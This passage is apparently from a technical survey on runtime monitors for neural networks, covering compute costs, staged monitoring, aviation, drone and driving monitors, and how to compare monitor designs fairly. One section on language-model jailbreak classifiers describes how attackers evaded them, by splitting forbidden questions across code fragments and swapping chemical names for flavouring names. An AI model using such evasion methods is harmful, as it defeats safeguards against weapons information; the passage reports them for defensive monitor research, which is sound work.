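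Testers also need to check the attack. More computation should no longer improve it, methods that don't use the network's gradients should not outperform it, and it should succeed almost every time when very large changes to the input are allowed. If it fails even then, the attack is probably faulty.

Anyone who claims that an ensemble makes attacks harder should measure how much harder, by comparing the effort, or the size of the change, that an attacker needs to reach the same success rate against one monitor and against several.

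## Computing cost and upkeep in systems with several monitors

A monitor uses time and memory on every input, including the safe ones, which are the majority. Engineers also have to keep it working when the network, the sensors or the surroundings change. Adding monitors multiplies some of this computation and upkeep, but monitors can share other parts of it.

### Time and memory

Ferreira and colleagues found in their 2021 benchmark that no monitor was best across all threats. They also measured how much time and memory each of the three monitors needed on a laptop. The memory figures are for monitors that cover 43 classes of traffic sign.

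| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN (output confidence) | 0.025 s | 1.5 MB |
| Box test (hidden values) | 0.053 s | 6.4 MB |
| Reconstruction (pixels) | 0.222 s | 98.9 MB |
| All three in sequence | 0.30 s | 106.8 MB |

Running all three monitors in sequence takes 12 times as long as running ODIN alone and needs 71 times as much memory. ODIN alone could check about 40 images a second, while the three monitors together could check about three images a second. The reconstruction monitor accounts for about three quarters of the time and more than 90% of the memory, so the choice of monitors affects time and memory more than their number does. It uses this much memory because it has a separate 2.3 MB reconstruction network for each class.

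These figures are only illustrative, because each monitor ran in a different software library. The classifier alone took 0.0007 seconds per image in ODIN's library and 0.0070 seconds in the reconstruction monitor's, a tenfold difference unrelated to monitoring. ODIN needs little more than one extra run of the classifier and one calculation of gradients, but it took 35 times as long as the classifier's prediction, and much of that was probably software overhead. The paper's claim that no monitor except one version of the box test needed more than 0.07 seconds contradicts its own table.

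The classifier was also tiny by modern standards. Monitoring took about 97% of the total processing time, but a pixel monitor of the same size would take a much smaller share alongside a large network. A monitor that runs the classifier several times, however, needs more computation as the classifier grows.

### Three ways to reduce the cost

The cheapest way to add a monitor is to reuse values that the classifier has already computed. Softmax confidence, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and the box test can all use the same forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. If a forward pass takes F milliseconds and the scores take m_1, …, m_K, the total is

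F + m_1 + m_2 + … + m_K

If four monitors share one 20-millisecond forward pass and each takes 1 millisecond to compute its score, the total is 24 milliseconds, compared with 84 if each monitor ran the network separately.

Some scores can't share a pass because they depend on how the output changes when the input or the network is altered. The consistency score that Kalita and Singh tested needs six extra passes for its six altered images, and averaging 50 outputs, each with random parts of the network switched off, needs 50 passes. Ferreira and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, warn that such methods may be too slow or use too much power for many autonomous systems. Sharing also limits detection, because scores computed from the same features all miss threats that those features don't reveal.

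Engineers can also run monitors in parallel, so that the delay is the time of the slowest monitor rather than the sum of all their times. For the three monitors in the 2021 benchmark, the delay would fall from 0.30 to 0.22 seconds if the hardware could run them all at once without slowing any of them. Running them in parallel doesn't save energy or memory. Under the OR rule, a system can reject an input at the first alarm but can accept one only after every monitor has finished, so stopping early saves little when most inputs are safe.

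The third method is staged monitoring, in which an expensive monitor runs only when a cheap one is unsure. The cheap monitor accepts inputs that score at or below a lower threshold, rejects those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest on. If the two monitors cost c_1 and c_2 per input, and q is the share of inputs passed on, the expected cost is

c_1 + q × c_2

Suppose ODIN passes 10% of images to the reconstruction monitor. With the laptop timings, the average is 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.222, or about 0.047 seconds per image, compared with 0.246 seconds if both monitors check every image. Running ODIN first takes less time on average than using the reconstruction monitor alone as long as q, the fraction of images passed on, is less than 1 − c_1/c_2, where c_1 and c_2 are the times per image for ODIN and the reconstruction monitor. That limit is 89% here.

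When a monitor that uses little compute screens inputs for one that uses more, the second monitor can't correct the first one's mistakes on inputs it never receives. If the first monitor accepts 10% of the bad inputs, the system can't detect more than 90% of them, however good the second monitor is. If the second monitor catches 95% of the bad inputs it receives, and the first rejects none by itself, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Good inputs that the first monitor rejects are also lost. Many designs avoid this by leaving out the upper threshold, so that the first monitor passes on everything suspicious instead of rejecting it.

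Without an upper threshold, staging gives the same decisions as the AND rule but runs the second monitor, which needs more compute, only when its output could change the outcome. This keeps false alarms low and lets engineers set a loose threshold for the first monitor, but the first monitor has to react to every threat. Softmax confidence would be a poor first monitor if attacks are possible, because it would accept confidently misclassified images before an attack monitor could examine them.

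Designers of a vehicle may also provide too little computing capacity if they plan for the expected load. In thick fog, the lighter monitor might pass almost every frame to the second monitor, so the computer needs enough capacity for c_1 + c_2 whenever a decision has a deadline. A data centre that serves many users can plan for something closer to the average. For threats that change slowly, a vehicle can save computing more simply by checking fewer frames. A fog monitor that checks one frame a second instead of 30 does 97% less work, but a monitor for attacks has to check every frame.

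### Monitors for aircraft, drones and cars

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration in which a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
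- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate of the other two.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data and helps determine when the system can resume normal operation after an intervention.

The system's selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, normally GPS, rather than counting alarms or blending scores. Another component then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. To provoke errors, Cofer's team took networks trained on only morning or only afternoon images and ran them at other times of day. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe,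 but the presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates and no comparison with a single monitor.

Three of the system's four monitors measure distance, and they are not specialised by threat. Any of them can reveal that the aircraft has left the centre line, whether because of low sun, an attack or an ordinary mistake. Having three mainly protects against losing a sensor, for example when the GPS signal fails. Such monitors are possible because other instruments can measure position. As noted in the 2025 survey, simple sensors can't check a purely semantic judgement, such as which animal a photograph shows.

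Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared a single monitor with combinations of monitors in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*. Their system helps a failing drone find a landing zone away from roads, cars and buildings. A network labels every pixel of a photograph taken from about 50 metres, and the system ranks possible zones by how hazardous they look. Processing the full 4K photograph would take about a minute, so the network uses a smaller version.

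The first monitor, which the other two build on, reruns the network at full resolution on a small patch around the proposed zone and rejects the zone if a dangerous class appears. The second looks for uncertainty that affects safety. It treats a pixel that could be a tree or a person as safe, because the drone descends by parachute, but rejects the zone if a pixel could be a tree or a road. The third runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and uses the variation between runs to make its uncertainty estimate more cautious.

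The system checks the best-ranked zone first and moves down the list until the monitors accept one. If they accept none, the drone opens its parachute where it is. This is staged monitoring by location, since the computationally heavy check covers only the places where the drone might land. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), which describes an earlier version, likewise explains that the system checks only small parts of the image because an emergency function has to be fast.

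Guerin and colleagues tested the monitors on 70 photographs, both unaltered and with five kinds of artificial disturbance. The safety gain in the table is the average reduction in the true hazard of the chosen landing zone, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using no monitor.

| Photographs | Monitors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Safety gain | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full resolution only | 82% | 11% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
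| Unaltered | All three | 91% | 21% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |
| Fog | Full resolution only | 66% | 20% | 0.099 | 0.5 s |
| Fog | All three | 81% | 33% | 0.067 | 30.1 s |
| Shifted pixels | Full resolution only | 70% | 14% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Shifted pixels | All three | 82% | 27% | 0.053 | 42.2 s |

The full system caught more dangerous zones but made the final choice of zone worse. Each false alarm sends the drone to a lower-ranked zone or leaves it with only the parachute. The full-resolution monitor alone had a higher safety gain than all three monitors together in every condition, although the difference was only 0.001 under changed brightness. Adding just the second monitor raised the gain from 0.144 to 0.164 under changed brightness but lowered it in the other five conditions.

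The repeated runs added more than 20 seconds in every condition and changed the results very little. Guerin and colleagues suggest that the results barely changed because only two layers of their network have parts that can switch off at random. A different network might benefit more. They also did not adjust the combinations to the same false-alarm rate, so a stricter threshold might have made the additional monitors useful. The experiment shows why the effect of added monitors on the system should be measured, but it is not evidence against specialising monitors by threat, because all three look for errors in general. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) also evaluates emergency landing by the wrong zones detected and by the zone finally chosen, and notes that only the second measure takes proper account of false alarms.

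The clearest division of labour is in a monitor for self-driving cars, described in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021). The monitor checks the list of surrounding objects that a car's perception system produces, along with each object's position and speed. Its sensor check divides the area around the car into a grid and uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to mark the cells where the laser hits something. If a listed object has no occupied cells, it may not exist, and if an occupied cell has no listed object, the perception system may have missed one.

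The plausibility check uses no sensor data of its own. It tests whether an object's movement between two updates is physically possible. Suppose the system reports that a car's speed has jumped from 10 to 13 metres per second in a tenth of a second. That implies an acceleration of 30 m/s², far above the limit of 7 that Buerkle and colleagues set. Allowing for measurement error, the smallest sudden change in speed that the acceleration test can detect is

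7 × δt + √2 × Δv

where δt is the time between updates and Δv is the uncertainty of each speed measurement. With an interval of 0.1 seconds and an uncertainty of 1 m/s, it is 2.1 m/s.

Buerkle and colleagues inserted errors into correct object lists from a driving simulator. The table shows roughly how large an error had to be before each check detected it reliably.

| Error | Sensor check | Plausibility check |
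|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | 0.7 m | Not detected |
| Occasional position error | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Occasional speed error | Not detected | 2 m/s |

The sensor check catches a constant position error because the laser detects the object in a different place. The plausibility check misses the error because an object that is always one metre out of place still moves normally. Only the plausibility check can detect a wrong speed, because the grid contains no information about movement. Neither check detects a constant speed error of 3 m/s, the size that Buerkle and colleagues consider critical. It puts the object only 0.3 metres from its predicted position after a tenth of a second, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

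The sensor check raised no false alarms until the noise in the objects' positions reached about 0.3 metres, and the plausibility check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. On real LiDAR recordings, the sensor check found about 90% of large constant position errors and missed most of the rest because the affected objects were hidden behind others. The speed errors were all artificial, and the errors of real perception systems may be harder to detect.

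On a modest processor that could meet automotive safety standards, the sensor check took about 18 milliseconds and the plausibility check about 13. Even run one after the other, they would fit into the 50 to 100 milliseconds between typical updates. Buerkle and colleagues had earlier built a single monitor that tracked positions and movement in one grid. It detected errors well, but creating the grid alone took more time and more processor cores, even on a faster computer. Two simple specialised monitors can therefore need less computation than one general monitor. The paper measures how well each check detects errors on its own, but does not compare the pair with the earlier monitor on the same errors.

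### Monitors for language models

Companies that run language models have to monitor very many inputs, and each extra check adds to the computation needed for every reply. Meta uses *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source framework, as a last layer of defence for AI agents that edit code or act on untrusted web pages and emails. It lets developers define safety policies for a particular use.

Anthropic has published more detailed measurements of computing use in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

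Attackers found ways to evade both classifiers. They could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model replace chemical names with the names of food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that did not receive the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

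Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 8.8 | 1 |
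| Two stages | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| Two stages with probes | Lowest of the four | 0.025 |

With both systems set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the single classifier had half the rate of high-risk jailbreaks of the older, separate pair. This is one of the few comparisons between one monitor and several at the same false-alarm rate. But the single classifier had only two high-risk jailbreaks, and at the older pair's rate it would have had about four, so the difference could be due to chance. The single classifier also used a larger model to check answers, and the two systems protected different language models. The older classifiers specialised in different parts of a conversation, not in different threats.

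The formula for expected compute can be applied to the two-stage system. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the large one, screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them on. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system's expected use is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the large classifier more efficient would therefore save little more compute, so the small one is the better target.

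The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but staging accounts for only a factor of 1.8. The other factor of three came from an updated large classifier and a more efficient setup. The two-stage system resisted jailbreaks about as well as the single classifier, although the questions and the payments to attackers had changed. Attackers found five high-risk jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts, none of which worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

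The final version saves more by reusing the language model's computation. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the internal values that the model has already produced for each token (a word or part of a word), and the logistic regression formula converts this sum into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The training method averages the sums over several tokens before the conversion, to stop one unusual token from triggering an alarm. If four tokens have sums of −3, −2, 5 and −4, the third alone gives a probability of 0.99, while the average of −1 gives 0.27.

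In one system, a probe checks all traffic and adds almost no computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier, which seem to detect partly different signs of harm. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used about 40 times less computation than a single classifier that read every exchange. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

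All of these classifiers screen for the same kind of harmful content, so the results support using different signals in stages and combining them to detect one threat, but they don't show that a service needs separate monitors for separate threats. A company that added a fraud monitor, for example, could reuse the model's internal values in a new probe, but would still have to train the probe and set its threshold.

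### Keeping monitors up to date

The work needed after a model update depends on what each monitor reads. A GPS or LiDAR check needs no new reference data when engineers retrain the network. A monitor of hidden values needs new class averages or boxes, and a linear probe needs new weights, because the same internal value may mean something different in the new network. Output monitors need new thresholds. Even a pixel monitor needs retesting if it is meant to catch wrong predictions, because the new network will make different mistakes.

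Engineers can recalibrate all the monitors with a single collection of recent safe images, so the labelling work need not grow with the number of monitors. Examples of threats are harder to reuse when the network is replaced. Old photographs of fog remain usable, but attacked images made for the old network may not fool the new one. If they don't, the engineers have to run the attacks again before retraining the attack monitor.

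The way the monitors' outputs are combined also affects how much work it takes to replace one. If each monitor has a fixed share of the total false-alarm limit, engineers only have to reset the threshold of the new monitor. If they tuned all the thresholds together or fitted weights to the scores, they have to repeat that work for the whole system. Fixed shares make maintenance easier, but the system detects somewhat fewer threats.

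In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar advantage in keeping the monitor separate from the network. When one model learns both to classify and to reject, any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model. With a separate monitor, a safety team can work independently and use an existing model without changing it. However, a separately trained pixel monitor may learn different features from the network it checks and so miss some of that network's weaknesses.

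Monitors can also supply data for later improvements. The survey recommends storing flagged inputs so that people can label them and use them to retrain the network or test new monitors. This collection leaves out the errors that the monitors missed, so engineers who want to find those errors should also label a random sample of accepted inputs.

Maintenance is especially demanding in aviation, where engineers have to justify every component to the authorities. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues propose several diverse monitors for one network, each with its own task, such as detecting hardware faults or unfamiliar inputs. They had built only a small part of the system and expected a full version to be extremely difficult to build, partly because of the monitors. They conclude that in safety-critical systems, only the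 most valuable uses of neural networks justify the effort. They base this judgement on experience and report no measured maintenance costs.

### Matching responses to alarms

The strongest practical reason for keeping separate alarms is that they can trigger different responses. The 2025 survey lists several repairs that work only for a particular cause:

| Cause of the alarm | Possible response |
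|---|---|
| Fog or smoke | Remove the haze from the image and classify it again |
| Water drops or damaged pixels | Fill in the affected parts |
| Failed sensor | Switch to a backup sensor |
| Too little detail | Use a higher resolution for part of the scene |
| Adversarial example | Rule out the predicted class and try to recover the original one |
| Confusion between similar classes | Give a broader label, such as "vehicle" for a car or truck |

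After a repair, the monitors should check the new prediction too, because the repair may have failed. This adds to the delay, so a fast-moving vehicle may have to slow down first.

Some graded responses do not require specialised monitors. The aircraft in Cofer's demonstration continues, slows down or halts depending on how far it might stray, whatever the cause. A general monitor could do something similar with two thresholds, a lower one for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

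A response that depends on the cause is only as good as the diagnosis. If H(r, k) is the harm that results from response r when the cause is k, the expected harm is

P(1|x) × H(r, 1) + … + P(K|x) × H(r, K)

where P(k|x) is the probability of cause k given the alarms on input x. The system should choose the response with the lowest total. Suppose an alarm could come from fog or an unknown object, and the harms, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

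| Response | Fog | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the haze and drive on slowly | 1 | 20 |
| Brake | 5 | 2 |

If the probability of fog is 70%, driving on has an expected harm of 6.7 and braking 4.1, so the car should brake even though fog is the more likely cause. Driving on is better only when the probability of fog is above 82%. A diagnosis that is right 71% of the time, the accuracy Jaziri and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, might therefore leave the response unchanged in many cases.

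Finding the cause of a fault is a separate research problem. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents a perception system and its diagnostic tests as a graph, and identifies the fault from the pattern of test results. It evaluates several algorithms for this on Baidu's self-driving software in a simulator. The approach is better suited to systems whose parts can be checked against one another, such as a car with several sensors, than to a lone image classifier.

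The right response can also depend on the situation. Forsberg and colleagues point out that an aircraft approaching an airport must above all avoid mistaking a motorway for a runway, while one about to land must detect any obstacle, even if it can't tell a car from a fire engine. The aircraft's height is known, so even a general monitor could use a different threshold and response for each phase of the landing.

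## Comparing the two designs on equal terms

Published results rarely settle whether a particular system needs one monitor or several, because the designs they compare usually differ in more than the number of monitors. Engineers can get a clearer answer by testing both designs on their own system. They first have to decide what counts as a correct rejection, since this can change which monitor does better.

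### Unusual inputs or wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues measured how much monitors' results depend on whether they are scored on rejecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs or wrong predictions. Like the later threshold experiment by Dang and colleagues, their study paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers with nine threats each: three collections of new classes, three changes in conditions and three attacks. They ran each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

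The comparison began with an imaginary perfect OOD monitor, which rejects every image from the threat collection and accepts every ordinary one. On new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught even fewer under changed conditions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

On new classes, the only errors the perfect OOD monitor missed were on ordinary images, so its result depends heavily on the share of novel images in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 ordinary images. If the test adds 10,000 novel images, the monitor catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If it adds only 100, the monitor catches 100 of 800, or 12.5%.

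Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 tests. The box test clearly had the highest detection rate when they scored the monitors on detecting wrong predictions, but not when they scored them on detecting OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually high internal values before computing a score, was also clearest when they used wrong predictions. An engineer who relied on the OOD results could therefore have picked the wrong monitor.

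One weakness of the comparison is that the box test needs no threshold, while the other monitors used the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The study leaves open how engineers would find that threshold. False-alarm rates also differed, so the box test may have caught more errors partly because it rejected more images.

No exact replication seems to have appeared, but work from 2026 has found the same gap elsewhere. Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM detected unfamiliar images well but ordinary mistakes no better than chance. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found a similar split for a classifier that looks for signs of disease in recordings of brain activity. A generative detector was excellent at finding unfamiliar recordings but gave little indication of which familiar ones the classifier would get wrong. Softmax confidence did the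 reverse, although it failed at the very highest confidence values. *OODBench* (2026) observes that OOD research has gradually moved from finding new classes towards finding failures.

### What to keep the same

A test should compare at least three options: the best single score, a general monitor that merges all available signals into one score, and the specialised ensemble. If the merged score does as well as the ensemble, the ensemble's advantage over the best single score comes from using more signals, not from specialisation.

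All three should monitor the same frozen model, because differences between classifiers can change which monitor looks better. In results from Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate whether a prediction is right, separated right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100 better than averaging 50 softmax outputs did. But the classifier trained for averaging was more accurate, so it made fewer errors to catch. Averaging did better on the area under the risk-coverage curve, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its errors are separated, with 67.0 against 72.7 (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better).

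The result may not carry over to another model. When *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) replaced only the underlying vision-language model, the best out-of-distribution detector changed in 7 of 13 settings.

Each complete system should have the same false-alarm rate, measured on predictions that the model got right. Engineers should repeat the test at several rates, because a design that does better at 10% may do worse at 2%.

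Both designs should also have the same computing budget, including the maximum delay allowed on the intended hardware. If the ensemble needs 40 milliseconds and the general monitor needs 10, engineers should try to use the remaining 30 to improve the general monitor, for example by adding a second network. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares failure scores on identical images and includes comparisons with equal computing budgets for inference.

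Equal tuning data means that the general monitor gets every threat example that the specialists get. Engineers also have to keep the data for different jobs apart. *ShiftGuard* provides a useful model:

| Job | Images |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier | 45,000 |
| Choose the training checkpoint | 2,000 |
| Compute the class averages for the distance score | 1,000 |
| Fit the weights for combining scores | 1,000 |
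| Set the thresholds | 1,000 |
| Final test | 10,000 |

A random split may not be enough if some images are nearly identical, so Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in the same set. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) fitted its combined scores on half of the patients at one site, then tested them on the other half and at outside hospitals.

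### Which threats to include

The test should report a detection rate for each threat, identify the lowest, and withhold at least one threat from all tuning. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued that the unusual inputs available during development may differ from those a system meets in use. They use one dataset as normal data, another as unusual inputs for tuning and a third for testing. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a similar idea across kinds of threat, tuning detectors on new classes and testing them on attacked and computer-generated images.

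Engineers with examples of four threats can run the test four times, withholding a different threat each time. They have to leave out the specialised monitor for that threat as well as its images. If they set the thresholds without fog images but keep a monitor designed for fog, the ensemble still benefits from knowing about the threat in advance.

Some test inputs should combine threats, such as an unknown animal in fog. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on mixtures of known and new classes, all under the same change in conditions. On ImageNet, the AUROC of detectors that relied on the training distribution fell to around 0.5, which is chance. A detector that passes separate tests on fog and new classes could therefore fail when both occur together.

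Where an attack is plausible, the test also needs an attacker who knows each complete system and adapts to it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even with the conditions equal, engineers still need to weigh missed errors against false alarms. Guérin and other researchers proposed three measures for this in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is after the system acts on an input, and M a score for how well the system carries out its task. The subscript f stands for the model alone, fm for the model with its monitor, and f* for a model that is always right. Averaged over all inputs,

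safety gain = S_fm − S_f

residual hazard = S_f* − S_fm

availability cost = M_f − M_fm

Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. For a classifier, the simplest version sets S to 0 when the system accepts a wrong prediction and M to 0 when it rejects a right one. Both are otherwise 1. The measures then become

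safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / all inputs

residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / all inputs

availability cost = right predictions rejected / all inputs

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong. The table below uses invented figures to show how many of these errors a general monitor and an ensemble of specialised monitors would each catch at false-alarm rates of 2% and 10%.

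| Cause of error | Errors | General, 2% | Ensemble, 2% | General, 10% | Ensemble, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 40 | 26 | 14 | 34 | 28 |
| Fog | 30 | 15 | 14 | 22 | 27 |
| New classes | 20 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Attacks | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All errors | 100 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Right predictions rejected | | 18 | 18 | 90 | 90 |

In this example, the specialists have to share the false-alarm limit, so when the limit is 2%, their thresholds are too strict to catch many attacks. Loosening the thresholds helps the specialists more than it helps the general monitor, which still misses most attacks.

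If a missed error costs C and a needless stop costs 1, the average cost per image is

C × residual hazard + availability cost

| Design | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Total cost if C = 1 | Total cost if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| General, 2% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.518 |
| Ensemble, 2% | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.618 |
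| General, 10% | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.390 |
| Ensemble, 10% | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.290 |

The general monitor at a 2% false-alarm rate is the best choice if a missed error is as bad as a needless stop, and the ensemble at 10% is the best choice if a missed error is ten times as bad. The two are equally good when this ratio, C, is 2.4. C affects the choice only because it determines which false-alarm rate is worth accepting. At either rate alone, both designs reduce availability by the same amount, so the choice between them would not depend on C.

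The comparison also depends on the mix of threats. If 80% of errors were ordinary mistakes and the other threats kept their relative proportions, the general monitor at 10% would catch 80% of errors and the ensemble 73%. Engineers with a better estimate of the mix can redo this calculation using the results for each threat.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The ensemble caught 8 of 10 attacks at the higher false-alarm rate, but a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The overall lead of 80 to 70 is also uncertain. For example, the ensemble might have caught 20 errors that the general monitor missed, and missed 10 that the general monitor caught. Two equally good designs would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time.

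In real data from the runway system, Dario and colleagues' last-layer monitor had a safety gain of 0.040 and an availability cost of 0.066, while all three monitors together had 0.097 and 0.311. The ensemble therefore adds 0.057 to the safety gain and 0.245 to the availability cost, so it is better only if a missed error is more than about 4.3 times (0.245/0.057) as harmful as a needless rejection.

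The simple version treats all errors as equally harmful. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* points out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit is worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit. Engineers can give S different values for the two errors. They can also measure the effect on the whole system instead of judging each prediction.

In the same work, the researchers did this with a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor combined a contrast check with a check for objects that appear too suddenly to be plausible. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare.

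| What the test measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting pedestrians | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%, although it looks good when judged by detection errors. The simulated car stayed stopped after an alarm, so one early false alarm could make it unavailable for the rest of the run. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the same three measures to compare monitors for automated driving.

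### How comparisons go wrong

A common mistake is to tune the threshold on the same threat used in the test, which shows up in the results as a separate threshold for each threat. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticises benchmarks for setting thresholds this way, because a deployed monitor needs one threshold for all threats. The widely used false-alarm rate at 95% detection has this problem when researchers report it separately for each threat, because the bad inputs in each test determine the threshold. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids the problem because researchers can set the threshold using only normal data.

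Other papers report AUROC without a working threshold, which can hide a large difference between monitors. Suppose monitor A gives 60% of bad inputs higher scores than any good input but can't distinguish the other 40% from good ones. Monitor B gives 60% of good inputs lower scores than any bad input but can't distinguish the other 40% from bad ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, A catches 62% of bad inputs and B only 12.5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, concludes that for hard-to-detect anomalies, engineers have to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

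An ensemble may also do better just because it uses more computing. This is a concern when a paper gives no timings, or when the ensemble runs several networks and its competitor runs one. Extra computing does not always help, however. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) used medical scans to compare single scores with an ensemble that needs the outputs of several networks. The ensemble did better when the patient population changed, but showed no clear advantage over the paper's two proposed scores when the scanning protocol changed.

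Averages can hide a threat that a monitor misses almost completely. In the invented example, the general monitor catches 70% of all errors at the higher false-alarm rate but only 20% of attacks. A single overall score with no results for individual threats is the sign of this mistake. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tested OOD detectors on five types of shift and found that they often failed on some types because researchers had developed them for others. Pooling data from different places can mislead in a similar way. In the study of medical scans, one of the two proposed scores looked better when the researchers ranked cases from all hospitals together, and the other looked better when they ranked cases within each hospital.

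A monitor can also achieve a high detection rate by rejecting nearly everything. In Dario and colleagues' test with the mildest image noise, the monitor that checks image properties left no residual hazard, but it rejected 99.8% of all the images (the sum of its safety gain, 0.319, and its availability cost, 0.679).

Some papers compare an ensemble only with its own members or with no monitor. Kalita and Singh note that elaborate scores have rarely detected failures better than simple ones in careful evaluations, so a strong single monitor is an essential baseline. In *ShiftGuard*, adding feature distance to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 0.92 to 0.88. The 1,000 images used to fit the weights contained only 76 errors, which may have been too few.

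It is also useful to compare detectors with random and ideal rejection. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found that rejecting the inputs that detectors flagged closed at most 37% of the gap between the two. Comparing the detectors only with one another would show which was best, but not that even the best one left most unreliable predictions in place.
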